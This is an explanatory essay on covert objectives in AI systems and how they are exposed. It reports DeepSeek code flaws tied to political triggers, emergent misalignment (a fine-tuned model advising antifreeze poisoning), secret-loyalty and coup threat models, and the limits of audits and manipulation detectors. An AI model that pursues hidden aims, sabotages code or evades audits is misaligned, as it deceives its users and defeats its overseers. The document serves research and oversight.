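A company without xAI's ties to the administration might have suffered more. Musk had recently worked for the administration, and a former Pentagon contracting official said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere", according to Senator Warren's office (2025). In 2026 SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images, not because of politics (Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)).

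The loss of trust could matter more in the long run. The writer Max Read argued in May 2025 that Musk's interventions might work against him, because people may believe a chatbot that seems like an oracle, but once they have seen its owner adjust it, they can treat it with the suspicion they would apply to a newspaper or a cable channel. Users had another reason for suspicion that November, when Grok called Musk "the single greatest person in modern history" and he blamed "adversarial prompting" (Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*). It's unclear how many users Grok lost over this, and people who share Musk's politics may have liked it better afterwards.

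### DeepSeek-R1 and political trigger words

Grok's problems were easy to see because they appeared in its written replies. A hidden political aim could also affect work that few people check closely, such as computer code.

The American security company CrowdStrike tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the code for security flaws, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

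CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these descriptions had anything to do with the programming. In a separate test, the researchers asked for a website for Uyghurs, and the model built one whose administration page was open to anybody. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder.

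#### How strong the evidence is

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results. CrowdStrike gave the exact rate for one very specific scenario, and Uren assumes the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of Tibet were lower.

The size of the test makes this a reasonable worry. Each scenario produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, about 20 more than the baseline would predict. If the descriptions had no effect, the worst of 121 scenarios would still probably reach 24% or 25% by chance. The Tibet figure is only slightly higher. CrowdStrike's statement that several triggers had significant effects is better evidence, but it would be more convincing if it included the numbers. The company also sells security products, so it benefits when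 customers worry about code written by AI.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the model learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, which affected the code it wrote. If so, the flaws are an accident rather than a covert objective, and they hurt DeepSeek, because developers abroad have plenty of other models to choose from.

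#### Whether legally required censorship is covert

China publishes its rules for AI services. They require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. When a model refuses a request, the user knows that something is wrong and can try another model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for it in its reasoning.

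Censorship of this kind is therefore mostly overt, at least to people who know where the model comes from, and becomes more covert the less a user knows about its origin. Companies can build free models like R1 into their own products, and their customers may not know that a product contains a Chinese model, much less have read Chinese law. The law is public, but those customers are unlikely to learn about the censorship from it.

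A published law also discloses only what it describes. A careful reader might learn from it that the model will avoid certain subjects, but not that it will leave a Tibetan power station easier to hack. If DeepSeek ever did that on purpose, it would still be covert despite the law.

Governments and politicians have acted on the suspicion anyway. Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had already banned DeepSeek's models from government devices. An American congressman who wanted a similar ban cited CrowdStrike's research as proof of the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, although CrowdStrike had not concluded that much.

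### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's explanation relies on an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, discovered by accident while studying models they had trained to write insecure code. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

After training, the model did this more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested muffins with antifreeze. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning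 that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

Their control groups matter most to a deployer. One model was trained on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it stayed harmless. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for teaching purposes, and it stayed harmless too, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. So insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, which appeared when the model learned to slip the code to people who hadn't asked for it.

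This experimental evidence supports the fourth premise, that a hidden aim damages the system even while it stays secret. A model trained to act against its users in one respect may also act against people generally, including the deployer that trained it.

Nobody fully understands the cause. OpenAI's researchers think a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that examples of bad behaviour strengthen a malicious one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that was rewarded for bad answers sometimes called itself a "bad boy" in its written reasoning. Later work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) suggests that training settles more easily on general bad behaviour than on one narrow exception to good behaviour.

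#### Later results and limits

The 20% came from questions the researchers had selected. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no effect unless the researchers asked it for code. But a group at Imperial College London got rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports.

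Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison so far. They trained eight freely available models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. They scored each change as

shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the share of bad answers before the training and r₁ the share afterwards. If bad answers rise from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

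The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models, so the problem may be shrinking, though the training method may have failed to reach most of Qwen's unusual internal structure. Model size made no clear difference. On the eight questions from the original study, models trained on insecure code gave practically no harmful answers, although they did discriminate more. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other language models as judges, so individual scores could change if the experiment were repeated.

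Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the effect was sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. They trained one model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to reverse the effect and even prevent its return. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the quick reversal largely disappeared.

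A deployer could also avoid much of the damage. In another of the original experiments, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, and otherwise seemed normal. All these experiments used examples that would hurt someone, and a mild preference for one brand of mattress might not affect a model's other behavior at all. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books were instructed through a prompt, with no retraining, and they served the sponsor without becoming hostile to customers.

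### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty differs from emergent misalignment, such as a chatbot recommending antifreeze, because it has a beneficiary. Somebody has deliberately made the model serve a particular actor, whom researchers call the principal. The principal might be a foreign government, an executive at an AI company, or anyone else with enough access.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range from narrow to broad loyalties. A narrow loyalty makes the model do one fixed thing in one situation, which is close to an ordinary backdoor. A model with a broad loyalty would be closer to a human spy, because it would judge for itself when and how to help its principal. It would use its ability to interpret, which caused so much trouble for Grok, to serve the person hiding the aim.

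*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into freely available models, and that these can escape auditors who can only question the model. Its example from a deployed product is a leading model that looked up one person's views before giving some political answers, which sounds like Grok 4. If xAI's explanation is right, though, nobody intended this, and users could read the searches in the log.

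The fears are mostly about what models will be doing in a few years. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that AI already serves millions of military personnel on classified networks, supports targeting, and increasingly helps to develop its own successors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a foreign state that subverted a widely used American model could gain a lot of leverage without the United States noticing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. It describes a chief executive whose AI workforce makes the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation then passes the loyalty to the next, until it reaches military systems that can stage a coup.

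There is no known case of this. If it did happen, the argument that concealment defeats itself would be little reassurance. Someone planning a coup needs secrecy only until the day of the coup, whereas Trivago needed it for years because it earned a little from each click. If the coup succeeds, the plotter may also control the courts and regulators that would have punished him.

The consequences of getting caught might differ greatly depending on who the attacker is. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists the likely consequences for several kinds of attacker, but not for a company's own leaders. A rogue employee faces criminal prosecution, while a state faces diplomatic repercussions and perhaps sanctions.

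## How hidden objectives come to light, and how often

The proven covert objectives in the earlier cases all came to light, because nobody can describe one that is still hidden. This makes it hard to test the first premise, that exposure is likely. An outsider who sees ten firms get caught can't tell whether only those ten hid an objective or 100 did.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, challenges the common belief that conspiracies usually fail. Nobody can give an example of a secret that people are still keeping, so nobody can work out what share of secrets gets out. Hagen also points out that an exposed conspiracy may still have succeeded, since many conspirators need secrecy only until they have what they want. For example, newspapers revealed who had owned Crypto AG only after the CIA had finished with it.

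The known cases do show how long some secrets lasted. Vizio tracked viewers for 21 months before a news organisation reported it, GM sold driving data for about four years, and Volkswagen's software stayed secret through about seven years of American sales. But these figures are also biased. They make the usual time to exposure look too short, because a secret that began in 2015 and will last 40 years isn't in the sample yet.

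### The Arthur Andersen estimate

One way around the problem is to compare other firms with a group that suddenly came under so much scrutiny that most of their secrets came out. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen provided such a group. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had every reason to search the books carefully, as did journalists and investors betting that share prices would fall.

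Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny couldn't have deterred anyone from starting one. They then calculated

share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

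Suppose fraud was exposed at 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former Andersen clients. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and investigators found every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then the true rate was 6% in both groups and ordinary scrutiny caught a third of the frauds at the other companies.

The researchers' best estimate was a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines frauds that auditors uncovered with corrections to published accounts. Broader measures gave 47% for all securities fraud and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action. The word "fraud" is loose here, because nearly all the companies settled and no court decided whether they had meant to deceive.

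The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other firms and that investigators found every fraud at those clients. If the clients were unusually dishonest, the estimated share of frauds caught by ordinary scrutiny is too low, but the researchers found no sign of this in eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting from before the scandal. The second assumption is surely too strong, and it makes the estimate too high. If investigators missed some frauds, the true fraud rate in the example was above 6%, and ordinary scrutiny caught less than a third.

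The study covered only 25 months. If a third of existing frauds come out in that time, the exposure rate is about 18% a year, with a confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. Dyck and colleagues instead treat a third as the share that comes out at all. They have some evidence for this. If other companies' frauds had merely been slower to emerge, those companies should have had more exposures than the former Andersen clients between 2004 and 2006, and there was no significant difference. Even at 18% a year, a firm would have a better than even chance of keeping its secret for three years.

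#### Why hidden code may be different

Large companies have to pay an outside auditor to check their accounts every year, and the figures have to add up. No comparable inspector checks a hotel website's ranking formula, and a hidden weight in it wouldn't show up as an error.

Some cases in the data resemble covert objectives. In the researchers' earlier collection of securities frauds, 35% involved a company that broke some other law and didn't tell its shareholders. Sotheby's, for example, had fixed prices with its rival auction house, Christie's. A new auditor wouldn't necessarily have noticed such a violation, so even the heavy scrutiny after Enron probably missed many of them. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat the 47% for securities fraud as an upper limit.

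On the other hand, outsiders can buy a company's car or television and take it apart, which they can't do with its ledger. It's hard to say whether that makes up for the lack of an auditor. The Andersen figure is the best available starting point for estimates about hidden code, but nobody has found a similar natural experiment involving software.

### Who finds out

Outsiders caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. This method works if a system does something measurable and there is a standard to compare it with. Greyball did nothing outsiders could measure in this way, and the public learned of it from employees. Rivals often have the skill and motive to investigate, like the repair company that hired hackers to examine Newag's trains. Courts can force a company to open its code to experts, as happened to Trivago, but somebody has to be suspicious enough to sue first. Sometimes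 the system's own output reveals the objective, as when Grok answered questions about baseball with remarks on South Africa. Customers are bad at detecting a hidden objective when they see only normal-looking output, as the sponsored-book experiment showed.

There are no reliable figures on how often each route exposes a covert objective, but there are some for corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, read roughly 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, the SEC in 7% and shareholders in 3%. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

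The people whose job was to catch fraud caught little of it. Employees and industry regulators had an advantage because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work, while an outside investor would have had to look for it. The same probably applies to covert objectives, as the discoveries at Volkswagen and Crypto suggest.

### How many people can know

The more people know a secret, the likelier it is that one of them will talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put this into a formula. Suppose N people know, and each has a chance p of giving the secret away in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

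φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the expected number of leaks per year, which is close enough when it is small. The chance of at least one leak within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

He estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic science at the FBI's laboratory. His estimates ranged from about 4 leaks per million people per year for PRISM to 245 for the FBI.

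Over 25 years, a secret kept by 502 people has a 5% chance of leaking at the lowest rate and a 94% chance at the highest. The range is so wide that the formula isn't much help to a firm deciding whether to hide something.

A commenter on the journal's website also found a mistake in the mathematics. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that when the number of insiders fell over time, the original formula could make a leak less likely to have happened by year 40 than by year 30. That is impossible, because any leak that has happened by year 30 has also happened by year 40. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with the sum of the risks in each year, which didn't change the results for a group of constant size.

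The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All three secrets had come out, so they may make people seem more likely to leak than they are. But Grimes also deliberately favoured the conspirators by counting the whole staff of each organisation as insiders, including all 30,000 people at the NSA, which makes each person seem far less likely to leak. Nobody knows which of these opposite errors is larger. Hagen adds that the people who exposed these secrets had discovered the wrongdoing at work and hadn't taken part in it, so the number of people in a position to find out may matter more than the number who were told.

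If 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball for five years, Grimes's formula gives about a 0.1% chance of a leak at his lower rate and 6% at his higher one, yet Greyball leaked. One case can't refute the formula, especially one we know about only because it leaked, but it suggests that the lower rate is much too low for people who really know the secret.

A leak may not be enough, either. Crypto went on selling weakened machines for years after the 1994 television programme about it.

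The formula is still useful for comparing large secrets with small ones. Ross (2022) argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that reasoning of this type cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Volkswagen needed a team of engineers to create and maintain its software, but one person with the right access can add a sentence to a system prompt. That person may be able to do much more as AI takes over more of the work of training models.

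### Searching a model for a planted aim

AI may reduce the number of people who could reveal a hidden objective, but it also gives investigators a model to test. They can ask it thousands of questions, each in a new session so that earlier questions don't affect its answers. If they have access to its parameters, they can examine those too.

In March 2025 Anthropic published the results of what it called an auditing game. Its researchers had trained a language model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even when those programs rewarded silly things such as chocolate in every recipe. Four teams then tried to identify the aim, and three succeeded. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the teams that succeeded had access to the model's parameters and training data. The team that failed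 could only send the model questions, which is all most outside auditors can do.

A single unsuccessful team isn't much evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

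The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58% with the most effective tool, which had another model write a wide variety of texts for the target model to continue, outside the usual format of a conversation. Tools that examined the target's internal workings were less effective, and some did worse than chat alone.

This seems to contradict the auditing game, where access to the inside of the model looked essential, but the teams in the game also had the training data, which wasn't among the agent's tools. The best outside methods also required more control over the model's input than a customer has in a chat window. So an outside auditor may not need the parameters, but probably needs more access than an ordinary customer.

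Success varied a lot with the behaviour and how the model was trained. Using chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but much less well on models that had learned from examples. Questioning a model from outside can miss a narrow loyalty.

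The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better. But ten guesses is generous, because a regulator that accused a company of nine things it hadn't done and one it had would soon lose credibility.

#### Training models to admit their aims

A model that can identify its hidden aim could be trained to reveal it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, none of which involved a hidden aim. In each, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right.

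They then gave the model tasks with a second aim in the system prompt and told it to keep that aim confidential. In one task, it had to book visitors' flights only on American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address.

Without the training, the model denied having a hidden aim every time, but with it the model nearly always admitted to one and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. On a scale that combines missed aims and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Honesty about small factual errors had carried over to hidden aims, a much larger thing to admit. But the model still carried out those aims about as often as before.

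In this experiment the model could read its secret in the prompt. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses the harder problem of aims instilled by fine-tuning. It uses an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that makes a model describe what it has learned. This method achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, although the adapter's training had included no models like the ones tested there.

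But Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that these adapters missed some of the seven behaviours tested and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own version detected all seven and made about half as many false reports, but it needs the data that the deployer used for fine-tuning.

All of these methods alter the model or add something to it. A company could use them to check whether an employee or a supplier had tampered with its model, and anyone can use them on a model whose parameters are public. A deployer that planted the hidden objective has no reason to use them, so outsiders would need the power to demand access to the model.

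#### When hidden aims are rare

Another approach is to have a language model read another model's replies and flag the manipulative ones. Srivastav and colleagues tested this on a set of replies, half of which contained a hidden intention. When they told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for, it caught 88% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent replies. A real investigator usually doesn't know what to look for. Without that hint, the newer GPT-5.4 caught 73% of the cases, with the same 10% of innocent replies wrongly flagged.

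These error rates might be tolerable if half of all replies were manipulative, but in practice very few would be. The share of alarms that are correct is

precision = (c × r) / (c × r + f × (1 − r))

where c is the share of manipulative replies that the detector catches, f is the share of innocent replies that it wrongly flags, and r is the share of all replies that are manipulative. Take 10,000 replies, of which 100 serve a hidden aim. GPT-5.4 would catch 73 of them, and it would also flag 990 innocent replies, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. If just ten replies in 10,000 served the aim, the figure would be below 1%.

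However, an investigator can compare alarm rates instead of trusting any single alarm. In the first example, the detector would flag 10.6% of the model's replies, compared with 10% for a clean version of the same model. With roughly 40,000 replies from each, the investigator could be fairly confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. But the investigator would need to get hold of a clean version, and the deployer may have the only copy.

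Detection would also be harder in practice than in this test, where the manipulation was obvious and complete within a single reply. A careful deployer could spread it thinly over a long conversation.

### Who is in a position to look

A planted aim has some weaknesses that an accidental one doesn't. Somebody benefits from it, so investigators can list likely beneficiaries, such as foreign leaders and the heads of AI companies, and test how a model treats each of them. They can also plant similar aims in their own models and study the traces. An aim planted at one company is unlikely to be in its competitors' models, so a customer can have several companies' models check one another's work. Anyone who uses an AI system to plant an aim has to give it instructions, which may leave a record. Catching the person responsible also removes the source of the problem, whereas an accidental fault may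 come back the next time the company trains a model.

These advantages help against a spy or a rogue employee, but much less against a deployer that owns the logs and decides who may test the model. Checking one company's model against another's also fails if the same actor influences both.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the United States government is in this position. The bodies able to check advanced models for hidden loyalties, such as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the NSA, all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for aims that favour a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for aims that favour the president or their own superiors. The executive branch can also pressure every leading AI company, because it awards contracts, grants chip export licences and enforces competition law. A company might adapt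 its models to please officials without being asked.

The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. It doesn't cite any case of an official planting a hidden aim in a model, so its argument rests on the opportunity officials have to do so. But Swiss intelligence kept quiet about Crypto AG when it had a similar conflict of interest.

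Independent researchers can already test the commercial models that congressional offices use, but not a model on a classified network. Exposing a hidden objective there would depend almost entirely on the people who work with the model.

### What happens to employees who talk

Whistleblowers usually suffer for coming forward. Dyck and colleagues studied who reveals fraud, and in 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. Many said they wouldn't do it again.

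Money seems to encourage whistleblowing. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and the successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

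Most of the newer laws for AI staff protect people who report problems but don't pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. But the act covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A secret loyalty that could help someone seize power might count as a catastrophic risk, but a chatbot secretly promoting a product would not.

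An engineer who discovered the mattress instruction would have to rely on more general laws. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and deceiving consumers is illegal there. From August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The act bans some manipulative AI, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Srivastav and colleagues point out that such a ban is also hard to enforce if nobody can reliably detect the manipulation.

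An employee might still be able to claim a reward under the False Claims Act if a company sold the American government a model and lied about a hidden aim in it. The employee would have no claim if the government had asked for the aim, because nobody would have defrauded it. American intelligence staff can take concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but the law doesn't protect them if they give classified documents to a newspaper. Edward Snowden, whose leak finally discredited the NSA's random-number standard, has lived in Russia since 2013 and still faces espionage charges in the United States.

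## What exposure costs the deployer

Once a covert objective is exposed, the deployer may have to pay penalties and damages, repair or withdraw the product, trade on worse terms because people trust the deployer less, and accept supervision that limits what it can do later.

Penalties and damages are the easiest costs to count, because courts and regulators publish them. Repairs can cost more. Volkswagen's criminal fine in the United States was $2.8 billion, but its main settlement with American car owners in 2016 set aside up to $10 billion to buy back or fix about 475,000 cars and compensate their buyers. Software is usually much cheaper to fix, since an engineer can remove a ranking weight or a sentence from a prompt in an afternoon. But if the hidden objective was trained into a model, the deployer may have to retrain or destroy the model.

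Supervision can lead to large fines later. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine, but the settlement put it under a 20-year order, and breaking such an order carries a fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

Economists have to estimate reputational loss from share prices because no one bills for it. This loss varies more from case to case than the others, and whether the second premise holds often depends on it.

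### What concealment adds in law

Many covert objectives would break some rule even if the deployer announced them. For example, a car that exceeds emissions limits is illegal whether or not its maker admits it. But hiding the conduct has separate legal consequences.

A cover-up can help prove intent. Fraud generally requires proof that somebody meant to deceive, or at least knew what they were doing, which can be hard to show. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) recounts that before 1978 the SEC had difficulty prosecuting false accounts for this reason, until Congress let it charge companies over inaccurate books without proving intent. Volkswagen's engineers might have defended their switching rule as an odd piece of calibration, but that defence would not have been very convincing after their supervisors had told them to destroy the document explaining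 the rule.

Destroying evidence to obstruct an investigation is also a crime in itself. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction because its staff had shredded papers about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost almost all its business.

Managers can become personally liable for a cover-up even when the original event wasn't their fault. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the FTC was already investigating the company's data security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, hid the theft from the FTC and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and he received three years'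 probation.

Investors may sue too, if they bought shares at a price that depended on the secret or if the directors let the company break the law. Karpoff and colleagues note that in the second case, directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American firms are, can be personally liable. Shareholders sought $8 billion in such a claim against Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of Meta over Facebook's privacy violations. The directors settled during the trial in July 2025 for $190 million, about 2% of the amount sought.

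Concealment can give victims more time to sue. English law allows six years for most claims, but if the defendant has deliberately concealed an essential fact, the six years start only when the claimant discovers it or reasonably could have. In 2006 a borrower named Potter bought insurance with a loan from the lender Canada Square. More than 95% of her premium was commission for the lender, which didn't tell her. She found out in 2018, about two years after the usual deadline, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that she could still sue.

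Government fines don't always work this way. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that when the SEC seeks a penalty for fraud, the five-year time limit runs from the fraud itself, even if nobody could have known about it. A draft procedure for fines under the EU's AI Act also sets a five-year limit, which any of six investigative steps would restart, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). An American deployer that keeps its secret long enough may therefore escape the SEC's penalty, while an English one would remain open to claims from its customers.

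### The rules for AI systems and platforms

#### Deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general statute on hidden objectives in AI. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and applies to chatbots as it does to other products. It covers failing to disclose a sponsor if the omission is material.

The rule is broad, but the punishment for a first offence is often weak. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for deception unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. The maximum fine in those cases was about $53,000 per violation in 2025. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money directly through federal court. These limits help explain why the FTC's order against General Motors included no fine, while the states obtained more than $230 million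 under their own laws.

The FTC's AI cases in 2025 were mostly about exaggerated claims. It accused Workado, for example, of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had put it at 53%. In September 2025 it came closer to addressing hidden aims when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement. The orders didn't accuse any of the companies of deception.

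#### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

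A deployer breaks the rule only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold, and explains that under the European Commission's guidelines the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This seems to conflict with the word "purposefully" in the Act, but the relevant article covers systems with the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective.

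Most covert objectives would probably fail to meet the condition of harm. Recital 29, part of the act's preamble, includes harm to financial interests, so losing money can count. But a customer whom a chatbot persuades to buy a sponsored novel loses a few euros at most. A chatbot that steers people in financial distress to payday lenders is much closer to meeting the condition. The guidelines give a similar example under a related ban on exploiting vulnerable people: an algorithm that targets poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory financial products. Another of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with cognitive disabilities.

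Under the guidelines, assessments of harm should consider scale and cumulative effects, so a regulator could argue that a small loss to millions of people is significant. But the effects on individuals are also supposed to be material. It is an open question how courts will treat a covert objective that costs each of ten million users two euros, which is the type of harm hidden weights tend to cause.

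Which body enforces the EU's AI Act depends on who built the system. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises a chatbot when the same company provides both the chatbot and the underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a travel site's booking assistant that runs on another company's model. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement will depend on governments giving those authorities enough resources. It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

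Early enforcement has concentrated on matters other than hidden objectives. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's first formal requests, sent to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first real test concerned AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that a new ban on apps that produce fake nude pictures of people took effect on 2 December. Unlike a victim of one of those apps, who can see the harm in the picture, people deceived by a hidden sponsor mostly don't know that they have anything to report.

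#### The main parameters of a recommendation

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms that recommend content to state the main parameters of their recommendations in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

The act doesn't require a platform to publish the weights, so Trivago could have met such a duty by listing price first and the booking site's fee second, as its own expert did. EU consumer law goes further on paid rankings and, since May 2022, has banned search results that don't disclose payments for a higher ranking.

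The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, rather than for undisclosed ranking criteria. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case that the campaign group Bits of Freedom brought under the act's rules on recommendations. The court ordered Meta to let users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled one. The case concerned control over a feed whose existence and general purpose were publicly known.

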